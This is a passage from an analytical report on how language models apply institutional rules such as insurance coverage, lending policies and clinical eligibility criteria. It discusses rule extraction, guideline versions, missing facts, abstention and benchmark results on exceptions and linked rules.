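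A model given the right passage can still distort it by rewriting it. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by numbering the lines of the guidelines and having the model return only line numbers. An ordinary program then prints those lines, so the answer cannot contain invented or altered wording. Three clinicians from the research team rated the answers to 96 questions about a London hospital's guidelines. They found no major omissions, but 8% of the answers had minor omissions and 29% included more material than necessary.

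Another prompt told the model to copy out the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely. This gave shorter answers, but 17% left out something major. The line-number prompt had also told the model to include a line whenever it was unsure, which may explain the difference as much as the line numbers do. Either way, an institution that applies rules to cases should ask for too much text rather than too little, because a reviewer can skip an unnecessary line but won't notice a missing one.

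A rule can be copied exactly and still be incomplete. One answer about when a patient with ureteric colic (pain from a kidney stone) can go home left out a criterion on the stone's size and position that was in a separate table. The clinicians considered the omission minor because a doctor could easily look up the criterion. But in a system that returns a verdict, the missing criterion could decide the case. Ive and colleagues also had the model choose only one guideline before it selected any lines, so a list of emergency conditions in another document would not have reached the model.

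### The whole text

Giving the model the entire guideline removes the risk that a search misses an exception, and many guidelines are short enough to include in full. The ten NICE guidelines in the SafeLLM study average about 5,000 words. But the model then has to pick out the clauses that apply to the patient from many that don't.

Bergamaschi and colleagues compared full entries from the reference work with short, structured excerpts of the relevant part. Every model did better with the excerpts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2%. They suggest that full entries distract the model with recommendations for other patient groups, degrees of severity and stages of treatment. Even with whole guidelines supplied, three leading models reached the right outcome in only 63% to 75% of cases in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues,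 2026).

The 96.2% probably overstates how well the excerpts work, because they came from the same extracted records as the test cases and the reference answers. If the extraction had dropped a condition, it would have been missing from both the excerpt and the reference answer, and the model's score would not have fallen. Software compared the records with the source text, but no specialist checked the cases one by one.

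Giving the model the whole text of a guideline can also leave out documents that the guideline refers to. Voboril, for example, left out all 38 documents to which Erste Bank's lending principles refer. An institution that takes this approach has to decide how many references to follow.

### Extracting the rules in advance at Erste Bank

An institution can also select the rules once, before any case arrives, and have experts check the result. The Erste Bank prototype works this way, using Claude Opus 4.8.

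In the first stage, the model went through the 90 paragraphs of the lending principles one at a time. It could look up other paragraphs, read sample loan applications, and consult two annexes, one with thresholds for each country and one with the 16 official policy exceptions. The Austrian bank's rules differ from the wider banking group's in three paragraphs, and Voboril inserted the local version of those by hand.

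The model tends to discard any rule without a counterpart in the sample applications, so it may drop a rule for a rare situation that none of them includes, such as the emergency override in the injection rule.

Voboril ran the extraction five times, and each run produced 34 to 36 rules. Of the 37 distinct rules found, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. The runs also found 28 unexpected links between rules and policy exceptions. Many were valid, for instance because one paragraph referred to another that contained the exception. Extraction can therefore recover some dependencies that retrieval tends to lose.

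However, all five runs can agree on a wrong rule, for example if the model drops the same qualifier each time. The final list contained the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs, and Voboril took the wording of each from a run chosen at random. Comparing the wordings first would be safer. If they give different exceptions, the guideline paragraph is probably hard to read, and an expert should look at it.

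The second stage made 396 checks, each of one rule against one loan application. The model returned "compliant" 290 times, "policy exception" 41 times, "non-compliant" 38 times, "missing information" 25 times and "manual review required" twice.

"Compliant" could mean either that the application satisfied the rule or that the rule did not apply, for example because the company was below a size threshold. The total of 290 therefore does not show how often the model dismissed a rule as inapplicable, or how often it was wrong to do so. A separate "not applicable" verdict that named the failed condition would let a reviewer check those dismissals directly.

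The model missed two of the 13 known policy exceptions, and neither miss was due to a missing rule. In one, it answered "compliant" because the application already disclosed the departure from policy. The label "policy exception" was ambiguous. It could mean any loan that departs from policy or only one whose departure is undisclosed, and the model seems to have applied the second meaning. A clearer definition would probably prevent this error.

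The other miss was a factual mistake about covenants from an earlier loan, and better extraction would not have helped. When the model could not determine which loan the covenants belonged to, it could have flagged them for manual review.

Catching 11 of the 13 known exceptions is compatible with a true detection rate from about 55% to 98%. Voboril did not count false alarms, but some of the 79 findings of a policy exception or non-compliance were wrong, and others reported the same problem under several related rules. The study also gives no figure for how many problems beyond the 13 known exceptions the model missed among its 290 "compliant" verdicts.

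### What a stored rule has to contain

When the model checks one rule at a time, it effectively cannot apply any part of the guideline that the stored record omits. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents another design, Policy→Tests, developed for documents such as the EU's AI Act and the American privacy rule for health records. The table compares the two designs with what the injection rule would need, using invented details where the example has none.

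| Field | Entry for the injection rule | Erste Bank | Policy→Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Section 4, paragraph 2 of the policy | Document and paragraph number | Document, citation and passage |
| Version | In force from 1 January 2026, for requests made on or after that date | None | None |
| Scope | Members of the standard plan | No separate field | Who must comply, type of data, context |
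| Condition | A doctor requests a spinal injection | Yes | In the description only |
| Requirement | Six weeks of physiotherapy completed | Yes | Yes |
| Exception | Patient cannot tolerate physiotherapy, unless the last assessment is over a year old | Yes | In the description only |
| Links | Emergency conditions in Appendix B, always covered | References and policy exceptions | None |

"In the description only" refers to an inconsistency in the Policy→Tests design. Datla and colleagues describe fields for conditions and exceptions, but the formal definition in their appendix has neither and allows no additional fields. A program that enforced this definition would reject any record that contained an exception.

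The Policy→Tests software splits documents by paragraph, because single sentences lost their qualifiers and overlapping passages produced duplicates. A language model writes the records, and further model calls criticise and repair them. When Datla and colleagues compared the output with rules that people had extracted, the software found a rule in 55% of the relevant passages of the AI Act and in 71% to 76% of those in the other three documents.

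In a separate comparison with GPT-5-mini, the extracted conditions had an average similarity of only 0.44 to the human version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exceptions scored 0.91, possibly because most rules have none and two empty fields count as a match. Datla and colleagues list recurring failures, including softened or dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions, cross-references, and blurred differences between "may", "should" and "shall". The injection rule has a nested exception, and an extraction could turn NICE's "consider" into a requirement.

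Extracting the rules from all four documents with a language model costs about $20, whereas an experienced person needs five to eight minutes per rule. An institution can therefore spend its experts' time on checking. They should compare every record with the original paragraph, paying particular attention to which part of the rule each qualifier applies to. In the injection rule, the one-year limit applies only to the exception for intolerance. If the extraction attached it to the whole rule, the model would refuse a patient who had completed all six weeks of physiotherapy but whose file contained an old assessment.

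The expert should also read the paragraphs that the model discarded, because nobody will see them again, and follow every reference to a definition or an annex. If the software merges similar rules, the expert should check the merged ones, because two rules may differ only in a threshold. In the test with GPT-5-mini, merging reduced the share of passages with a matching rule from 94% to 89%. The expert can then work through some past cases using only the stored list, with at least one case for each exception and override. If a verdict is wrong, something is probably missing from the list.

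### New editions and conflicting texts

Neither design has a field for the rule's version, although the right answer often depends on it. The standard rate of French corporation tax was 33⅓% in 2018, fell in steps to 26.5% in 2021, and has been 25% since 2022. These rates come from successive versions of article 219 of the tax code. The versions have the same article number and nearly identical wording, so a search by meaning cannot distinguish them.

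Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested models on 209 questions about past or future French tax rules. With a search limited to current law, models answered 2.7% correctly on average. This low score was almost inevitable, because the researchers had chosen questions that no model could answer from memory and whose answers, with one exception, were not in the current text. The more informative result is that the average rose to 98.3% when the search covered all versions of the law and took the date into account.

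The search should filter strictly by date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about statutes fell substantially when the search no longer excluded texts from the wrong period. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that simply storing every edition repeats the unchanged provisions, so the top results may all be copies of the same clause.

Somebody also has to determine which date counts. For statutes it is usually the date of the events, according to *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), though newer provisions sometimes apply to earlier events. An insurer's policy might go by the date of the request or the date of the injection, so a request in December for an injection in January could fall under the old or the new edition. The stored record should therefore state which event counts as well as when the rule took effect.

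A model given the new text may still fail to incorporate all of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98% of the changes, but only 78% of its answers fully incorporated them. In a smaller model studied more closely, common faults included missing qualifiers and the wrong strength of recommendation, and some answers kept outdated content. Telling that model to prioritise the new evidence reduced the outdated content but did not make its answers significantly more complete.

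These results suggest that an institution should extract the rules from each new edition rather than ask a model to amend the old list. An expert can then compare the two lists and check every difference against the text. The institution has to keep the old edition available for older cases, but should leave it out of the model's input for new ones. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that an outdated edition made every model less accurate than no guideline, while the current one raised the average score by 15 percentage points.

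Two guidelines can also disagree while both are in force. *BMJ Best Practice* has American and international editions that differ on some treatments and thresholds. When given neither edition, the Gemini models scored 11 points higher on the American versions of the cases than on the international ones, apparently because they defaulted to American practice. Supplying the right edition raised the international scores by 19 points on average, and supplying the wrong one lowered the scores on both versions.

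Software can find some conflicts within a list of rules. Policy→Tests has an optional check that translates the rules into logic and searches for pairs in which one rule requires what the other forbids in overlapping circumstances. The check could raise a false alarm if the extraction stored "physiotherapy is required" and "physiotherapy is not required" as separate rules when the policy has only a requirement and its exception.

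If the conflict is real, someone with authority over the guidelines has to decide which text prevails. Voboril did this on a small scale by giving the Austrian bank's three paragraphs priority over the group's. Each decision should go on the list, because otherwise the model may resolve the same conflict differently from case to case.

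## Establishing the facts and stopping when they are missing

Even a complete list of rules produces wrong verdicts if the facts are wrong. Maria's file might contain a referral letter, a scan report, physiotherapy notes and years of older correspondence, but the injection rule depends on only four facts. The model has to find each one or recognise that it is missing.

### From a file to a few facts

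The usual method is to turn each condition into a narrow question. For the six weeks of physiotherapy, the model reports the dates of the first and last sessions and the part of the body treated. For the age of the assessment, it reports only the date, and an ordinary program works out whether more than a year has passed. The model also copies the sentence it relied on, so that software can check that the sentence is in the file and a person can read it in a few seconds.

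*Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* (Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the University Hospital Bonn. It reads letters from a memory clinic to find patients who might receive lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The model, gpt-oss-120b, runs on the hospital's own computers. For every fact, the model returns a value, a short reason and a word-for-word quotation, and ordinary code then applies the treatment criteria. The software forces the output into a fixed format, which prevents garbled records, but a correctly formatted record can still contain a false value.

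An exact quotation can also mislead if the context changes what it means. Doctors often write a long list of symptoms after a single "denies", and a model that picks "chest pain" out of the middle reports a symptom the patient doesn't have. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the language model Qwen Flash made this error. In another case, a patient's first platelet count was abnormal, but a later note described the result as probably erroneous. JEV, a model that chooses among fixed answers without writing text, still treated the count as evidence of a blood disorder. An old record can mislead in the same way, for example if Maria tried physiotherapy again after the April assessment and managed it.

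A fact in the file may also concern a different person or thing from the one being assessed. A stroke in the notes may be the patient's mother's, and the Erste Bank prototype could not distinguish covenants on the old loan from those on the new one. A model can also misread units, for example by treating six sessions of physiotherapy as six weeks of it. If it reads a yearly income as monthly, it overstates the borrower's income twelvefold and may make a risky loan look safe.

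Omissions from a record are harder to handle, because they are sometimes informative. A doctor would almost certainly mention a recent amputation in a discharge letter. For one of their datasets, He and colleagues told the models that if a record doesn't mention an important condition, this can support the conclusion that the patient doesn't have it. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, are stricter about insurance. If a file mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may infer that there was none, but an insurer's reviewer treats the evidence as missing.

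An institution therefore has to decide, for each condition, what to conclude when the file doesn't mention it, and record that decision with the rule. Maria's verdict depended on such a default, since D counted as false when nothing in her file pointed to an emergency. In Bonn, "missing" was a possible value for the amyloid test, the cognitive score and the brain scan, but apparently not for other illnesses or medication, where no mention counted as no contraindication. A default like this is only safe if the model has searched the whole file. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) warns in its grading instructions that information missing from one summary field may still appear elsewhere in the complete material.

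### How well models read real records

Miklitz and colleagues developed their system on 97 letters and tested it on 99 others. Two clinicians classified each test patient as eligible, not eligible or "potentially eligible", which meant that nothing ruled the patient out but essential data were missing. They then agreed on a reference verdict, which the system matched in 94% of cases. The clinicians' own first ratings matched it in 92% and 94%, though this comparison slightly favours them because they set the reference themselves. Accuracy fell to 80% when keyword rules read the letters and the rest of the system stayed the same. The keyword rules made errors when letters used unusual wording to report that a scan showed no bleeding, and they confused test results with the normal ranges printed beside them.

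In most of the system's six errors, the model had found the right passage but misjudged whether it met a criterion. For example, it treated psoriasis as an excluding immune disorder and a score on a depression questionnaire as major depression. Five of the six errors marked a potentially eligible patient as ineligible. Miklitz and colleagues consider this caution a safety feature, because clinicians can check any exclusion against the quoted passage. That works only if someone reviews the exclusions, and a clinic that uses the tool to find candidates may never do so. In an insurer's system, the same caution would produce wrongful denials. The study left out patients with incomplete documentation and used letters from a single clinic, so other files may be harder to assess.

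*Translating evidence into practice* tested a system that searched a San Antonio hospital's records for patients who qualified for a clinical trial. The system found 81.8% of the eligible patients, compared with 36.4% for manual screening. A quarter of the patients the system proposed did not qualify. The two detection rates fit a sample with only 11 eligible patients, of whom the system would have found nine and the staff four. The advantage over manual screening is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

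*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* tested three models on 341 pairings of 85 patients with candidate trials. The models identified between 83% and 92% of the eligible pairs. The small Mistral 7B scored highest, ahead of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, perhaps only because it labelled pairs eligible more readily. Models and reviewers disagreed more often on longer criteria. These tend to contain more qualifiers, so many of the errors may well involve exceptions.

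Most of these systems read notes that somebody had already gathered. In *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to look for the evidence themselves in a simulator of 20 healthcare programs, then complete the whole task, including the paperwork. The best agent completed 41% of the tasks in which it played the insurer's reviewer. An agent could fail at any step, so this figure does not measure fact-finding alone.

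### Four answers for each condition

A yes-or-no field leaves no room for a fact that the file doesn't contain. A better record allows four answers.

| Answer | Meaning | Example from the injection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The file shows that the condition holds | The notes record six completed weeks of physiotherapy |
| Not met | The file shows that it does not hold | The notes record that the patient stopped after two weeks |
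| Not shown | The file does not settle the matter | A letter mentions physiotherapy but gives no dates |
| Not applicable | The condition has no bearing on this patient | The age of the tolerance assessment, when the patient tolerates physiotherapy well |

The answers record whether a condition is met, regardless of its effect on the verdict. "Met" helps the patient's case under A but hurts it under C, because an old assessment cancels the exception.

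Many systems merge "not met" with "not shown", since neither lets the case through. This hides whether an applicant failed a requirement or just left out a document, and only the missing document is easy to fix. It can also hide how badly a model reads. In a test by He and colleagues, Qwen Flash answered 322 yes-or-no questions about real hospital notes. The notes did not contain the answer to 142 of them, but the model gave a definite answer to 128 of those, usually "not met". It recognised only 10% of the gaps, yet about 90% of the same answers would have counted as correct if the test had merged the two labels.

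Treating "not applicable" as "not met" is harmless for some conditions but gives absurd results for others. If a trial excludes pregnant women, a man passes that condition under either label. If the trial requires a negative pregnancy test, a system that records "not met" for men will exclude all of them.

### The injection rule with a missing date

Suppose the scanner cut off the top of the physiotherapist's note, so that Maria's file shows that she cannot tolerate the exercises but not when anyone last assessed this. Then A and D are false, B is true and C is unknown. Ordinary logic has only the values true and false, but three-valued logic adds "unknown". The negation of an unknown is unknown. An "and" statement is false if any part is false, and an "or" statement is true if any part is true, even if other parts are unknown. Otherwise, an unknown part makes the whole statement unknown.

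For Maria, "true and not unknown" evaluates to unknown, and so does "false or unknown or false". Her verdict is undetermined, so the insurer must request the date of the last assessment. The table shows what happens when other facts are missing.

| A: six weeks completed | B: cannot tolerate it | C: assessment over a year old | D: emergency | Verdict | What to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Unknown | False | Undetermined | Date of the last assessment |
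| True | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Covered | Nothing |
| False | False | Unknown | False | Not covered | Nothing |
| False | False | Not applicable | Unknown | Undetermined | Whether she has an emergency condition |
| Unknown | True | Unknown | False | Undetermined | Proof of six weeks' physiotherapy, or a recent assessment |

If A is true, no other fact matters. A system that stops at every gap would hold up such a patient for nothing.

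Step-by-step evaluation is sometimes too cautious when the same fact appears twice in a rule. For example, a policy might cover patients under 65 who have a referral, and also patients 65 or over who have a referral. For a patient with a referral but no recorded age, both halves are unknown, although she is covered at any age. A program can avoid this by trying every possible value of the missing facts and checking whether the verdict changes. Ten missing yes-or-no facts give only 1,024 combinations. The injection rule mentions each fact once, so either method works.

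None of this helps if the model writes "not met" where it should have written "not shown", because the calculation will then produce a firm verdict from a guess.

### Do models stop?

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when missing information could change the result. It used clinical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75 each add one point, an earlier stroke adds two, and two points mean high risk. An 80-year-old with diabetes is therefore at high risk even if nobody recorded her blood pressure. For a 60-year-old with diabetes and no other known risk factor, the result depends on the missing blood pressure.

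Watanabe and colleagues tested each of the eight models only on scores it had already explained correctly. With complete information and a plain prompt, the models were right at least 93% of the time. When information was missing but could not affect the result, they were right in 80% to 100% of cases. When the missing information did matter, they recognised this in only 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. Watanabe and colleagues also examined 125 errors in answers where the models had written out their reasoning. In 82% of these errors, the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing information.

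Seo and colleagues found the same tendency with real coverage criteria, the South Korean national insurer's rules for cancer drugs. They gave six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the official guideline and 222 invented patients. They listed each patient's facts, so the models had no notes to interpret, and the prompt explained when to answer "undeterminable". The models correctly classified 86% to 99% of the eligible and ineligible patients but only 45% to 70% of the undeterminable ones. In 196 of their 235 errors, the models filled in missing facts, and in 188 of those they declared the patient eligible.

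Some of these errors came from missing part of the rule. Certain drugs are covered only at designated hospitals, but most models missed this requirement, which appears in a footnote. When a model misses a requirement, nothing prompts it to check whether the case includes the facts needed to apply it.

In American unemployment insurance, one model erred in the opposite direction. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues wrote 250 questions with the help of Colorado's labour department and left decisive facts out of more than half. Four AI systems with access to the statutes and official guidance recognised an average of 15% of the incomplete cases as incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The 15% is partly a result of the standard prompt, which asked for a "clear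 determination" and did not mention that a case might be inconclusive. Still, the contrast with the Korean results suggests that an institution cannot assume which way its model will err when facts are missing.

### Prompting, reasoning and training

Stronger instructions help models stop when important facts are missing, but often make them do worse when none are. When Afane and colleagues told the models to withhold a decision if critical facts were missing, GPT 5.2 rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8% to 44% on incomplete cases and did no worse on complete ones. In Watanabe and colleagues' test, a prompt that encouraged caution made Llama 4 Maverick better at spotting gaps that mattered but worse at ignoring those that didn't. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on gaps that mattered and stayed at 100% on those that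 didn't. Having the models review their own answers did not help.

Afane and colleagues got the best results by splitting the work into three model calls. The first lists everything the law requires. The second marks each requirement as satisfied, with a quotation from the case, or as unaddressed. The third reviews those marks and determines whether any remaining gap could change the outcome. With Sonnet 4.5 used for all three, the system was right in 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. When a single call did everything, accuracy on incomplete cases dropped to 75%. The test cases were cleaner than real ones because the researchers only removed facts, while real claimants and employers also contradict each other.

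A checklist in the prompt is not enough by itself. Seo and colleagues instructed six models to verify each condition step by step, and none improved significantly. The models also had to find the conditions in a guideline full of subheadings and footnotes, which may have been the difficult part.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason at length before they answer made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that small and medium-sized reasoning models abstained less reliably than both ordinary versions of the same models and a group of 83 people. Switching reasoning on within one model seems to matter less. When He and colleagues switched it on in Qwen Flash, accuracy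 did not change significantly on any of three datasets, but the model took two to four times as long.

Reasoning models often notice that information is missing but answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of two open models on questions without enough information. The models noted the gap in 45% and 53% of cases but abstained in only 19% and 21%. When they did not abstain, they typically assumed a value and carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern.

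Gu and colleagues then trained both models to declare whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. Abstention on incomplete questions rose to 88% in one model and 72% in the other, while correct answers to complete questions fell by four to five percentage points. Without this training, instructing the models to check for missing information before answering produced abstention rates of 53% and 66%, with a slightly smaller loss of correct answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for ending their reasoning once they had identified a gap, which improved abstention by about 15 points and lowered accuracy by about three. Most of the training questions in Gu's study were mathematical, and both groups worked with fairly small models. It is still unclear whether a large commercial model would gain as much on insurance files.

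### The cost of stopping too often

Every unnecessary abstention delays a case and makes work for the person who takes it over. How much this matters depends on how many files are incomplete. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 lack a decisive fact, and its model performs as GPT 5.2 did in Colorado. The stronger instructions would prevent 60 premature verdicts, but the model would also decide 153 fewer of the 900 complete requests correctly, presumably because it would abstain on most of those 153. The same instructions looked like a clear improvement in the test, where most cases were incomplete.

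The exchange may still be worthwhile if a premature denial leaves a patient in pain for months and an unnecessary query delays her by two days. For a routine request with little at stake, it probably isn't. Stopping can also lead to more tests. In Bonn, 43 of the 99 patients were only potentially eligible, and many of them would have needed an amyloid test, which means a brain scan or a sample of spinal fluid. A related problem is that trial-matching systems that require a match on every criterion often exclude patients who may still be eligible, according to *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025).

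Some tests cannot detect excessive caution. One exercise in *Thomson* (2026) gives a model legal questions with missing facts, such as a claim about a goat that injured two farmhands, with no mention of who owned the goat or which state's law applies. Every question is incomplete, so the exercise cannot show whether a model that asks for more information would also do so when it already has all the facts it needs.

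An institution can avoid many needless queries by basing the decision to stop on the three-valued calculation rather than on the model's overall uncertainty. The model gives one of the four answers for each condition, and the calculation determines whether a gap can affect the verdict and which fact would close it. Maria's doctor then receives a request for one date instead of a letter asking for "further information". If many files lack the same date, the insurer can add a field for it to the request form.

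## Having the model apply the rules: exceptions and linked rules

Suppose the insurer's list of rules is complete, each exception sits next to the requirement it modifies, and a reviewer has checked the four facts in Maria's case. The model then only has to work out what the rules imply for her. The strongest models now do this almost without error when the rules are few and the facts are clear. They still make many mistakes when one rule's result decides how the next applies, when a case involves dozens of rules, or when the text relies on concepts that are new to them.

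### A pilot without a licence

Simpson and colleagues isolated this step by giving models the full text of the rules and the facts in labelled fields, such as age and flight hours. Their benchmark has 225 cases in four domains. Two domains cover the requirements in British citizenship law to know about life in the UK (56 cases) and to know English (43). The other two are an invented statute on certifying spacecraft crews (68) and an invented insurance clause on construction defects (58). They prompted the models for a verdict followed by an explanation and gave no advice about exceptions.

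Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got all 99 citizenship cases right. The citizenship rules offer several routes to the same result but have little nesting. The much smaller GPT-5-nano solved only 21 of the 43 English cases, so even rules like these can be too hard for a small model.

The spacecraft statute's flight readiness requirement has the same structure as the injection rule. An applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). Applicants aged 60 or over (B) are exempt unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 hours (D) is always exempt. The applicant therefore passes when A or (B and not C) or D.

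A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence applies for a suborbital mission. A is false because he has the hours but lacks the licence. B and C are also false. D is true and nothing else in the case disqualifies him, so he is eligible. In March 2026, Sonnet 4.6 refused him in all three runs and Opus 4.6 in two of three, while GPT-5.4 approved him every time.

The table shows this case and three similar ones. All four applicants are eligible, and the last three columns give the number of correct answers in three runs.

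| Applicant | A | B | C | D | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | False | False | False | True | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | False | False | Not stated | True | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | True | True | True | False | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Age 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | False | False | True | True | 0 | 3 | 3 |

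Simpson and colleagues think the models wrongly tied the 1,000-hour exemption to age. Models most often refused the 59-year-old applicant, who is one year short of the age exemption but has exactly enough hours for the 1,000-hour exemption. Simpson and colleagues use the term "exemption anchoring" for the broader pattern, in which a model gives too little weight to the remaining routes once the main requirement fails.

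That does not explain why Opus 4.6 refused the 60-year-old with a licence every time. She meets the basic requirement, so she needs no exemption. The orbital mission cancels her age exemption, and the model may have treated that as a reason to refuse her.

### The same test a month later

Opus 4.6 made seven errors in March and repeated them in all 70 further attempts. In April, Simpson and colleagues reran the spacecraft and construction tests with the same prompt and software.

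| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Construction, March | Construction, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not retested | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 | Not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | Not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | Not tested | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

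The construction test had 16 additional cases in April. Opus 4.6's unannounced improvement on the spacecraft cases is hard to attribute to chance because it had failed so consistently before. Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 62 to 60, which could easily be chance.

One of the errors that disappeared involved a threshold. The construction policy excludes damage that builders do to sound work in order to reach a defect. It restores this cover for projects worth at least £100 million, except for design defects, and includes design defects for projects worth at least £500 million. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused a design-defect claim on a project worth exactly £500 million but approved the same claim at £800 million. In April, it approved both.

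Since the strongest models now solved every construction case, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder ones. GPT-5.4 scored 19 with its default settings and 20 when set to reason first. Sonnet 4.6 scored 19 and Opus 4.7 scored 18. All three configurations that made errors failed the same case, a claim on a £200 million project. The project was large enough to restore the cover, but an earlier clause had already ruled the claim out because the damage was not a consequence of the defect. The models approved this claim anyway, whereas every error in March had been a wrongful denial.

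The way the researchers built this benchmark is a reason for caution, as is their stake in a competing rule engine. They wrote both invented rule sets themselves, and no construction insurance specialist checked the second. They added 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing what kind of case the models failed, so a score of 90% is weak evidence of how often a model would err on ordinary files. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship cases, and those are the ones leading models answered perfectly.

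Simpson and colleagues also withdrew a finding from earlier versions of the paper that GPT-5.4 solved only 7 of 11 exception cases at a low reasoning setting. When they repeated the test, it solved all 11, and they could not find any script that had produced the old figure. They had already corrected GPT-5.3's score from 3 to 7 out of 11 because their software had counted truncated replies as wrong answers. In their favour, they published the cases and individual results, and they reported the April improvements even though these weaken the argument for their product.

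### When one rule's result feeds the next

The spacecraft test applies a single formula to a few facts. In many guidelines, though, one rule's conclusion is an input to another rule. For example, whether an injection is covered might decide whether the insurer pays for a follow-up scan, which might decide whether the patient needs a new referral. An early mistake then makes the conclusions that depend on it unreliable.

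*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 96 scenarios that each depend on five rules. The researchers took simple if-then statements from government reports, contracts, how-to articles and book summaries, and had a language model complicate each one in five rounds. The finished rules average 71 words and the scenarios about 750. Each tested model had to pick the relevant rules out of 200, apply them and explain its answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded the answers from 0 to 100.

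GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 54, when all five rules came from the same type of source. When the sources were mixed, Opus 4.6 had the highest, 50. Average scores across models fell from 68 for chains of two steps to 40 for three and 31 for four. But individual scenarios varied a lot, and the correlation between chain length and score was only −0.29, so length is a poor guide to whether a model will fail a particular case.

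Part of the difficulty was finding the rules, which the insurer in Maria's case has already done. But the grader found at least one wrongly applied rule in 66% of the 291 answers that cited all five of the right rules. In a smaller comparison, Yu and colleagues gave three models only the five relevant rules. MiniMax-M2.7's score rose from 25 to 41, so removing the other rules helped, but most of the problem remained.

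Models applied rules with exceptions correctly 34.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the six types in the test. They did only about one point better on rules in which a condition or result had been reversed. Even their best rate, on rules that took priority over a conflicting rule, was 42.7%.

A model can find an exception and still apply it backwards. In one example, the rule was that unpaid fees accrue interest unless the parties have an effective written agreement to delay payment. The scenario contained only an email promising a draft of such an agreement, so interest was due. The model correctly found that there was no agreement, but concluded that interest therefore did not accrue. A reviewer who skimmed this answer could miss the error because the clause and the fact it cited were both correct.

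These scores probably understate what the models can do. Yu and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever the settings allowed it, and an answer that fell short of a criterion in any respect got no points for it. Most criteria concerned the intermediate steps, and the models got only 14% of the points for following the chain of rules, compared with 36% for the final answer. The automatic grader's scores correlated well with human graders' scores, at about 0.8 for GPT-5.5's answers, so automatic grading alone is unlikely to explain the low scores.

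### Policies with thirty rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a conversation between a user and a chatbot, together with a policy on what the chatbot may say, and asks it to list every rule the chatbot broke. Each model ran at the highest reasoning level it offered. Each of the 1,000 conversations comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditional rules, which can make one stricter, for a total of about 29. The third has about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten around an invented regulatory framework with its own concepts.

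GPT-5.5, the best model overall, produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better at the first and third levels (58.1% and 13.7%) but worse at the second (30.4%).

A list counts as wrong if it has a single rule too many or too few, so these figures understate the accuracy of the individual judgements. A model that judged each rule separately and was right 96.2% of the time would get the whole list right in about 54% of cases with 16 rules, 33% with 29 and 28% with 33. The first two numbers are close to GPT-5.5's actual results, so the longer list alone could account for its drop between the first and second levels. It doesn't account for the fall to 12.9%, which is presumably due to the unfamiliar framework. Other models dropped further at the second level. Grok 4.3, for example, went from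 52.7% to 19.3%, so the links between rules do seem to have caused extra errors.

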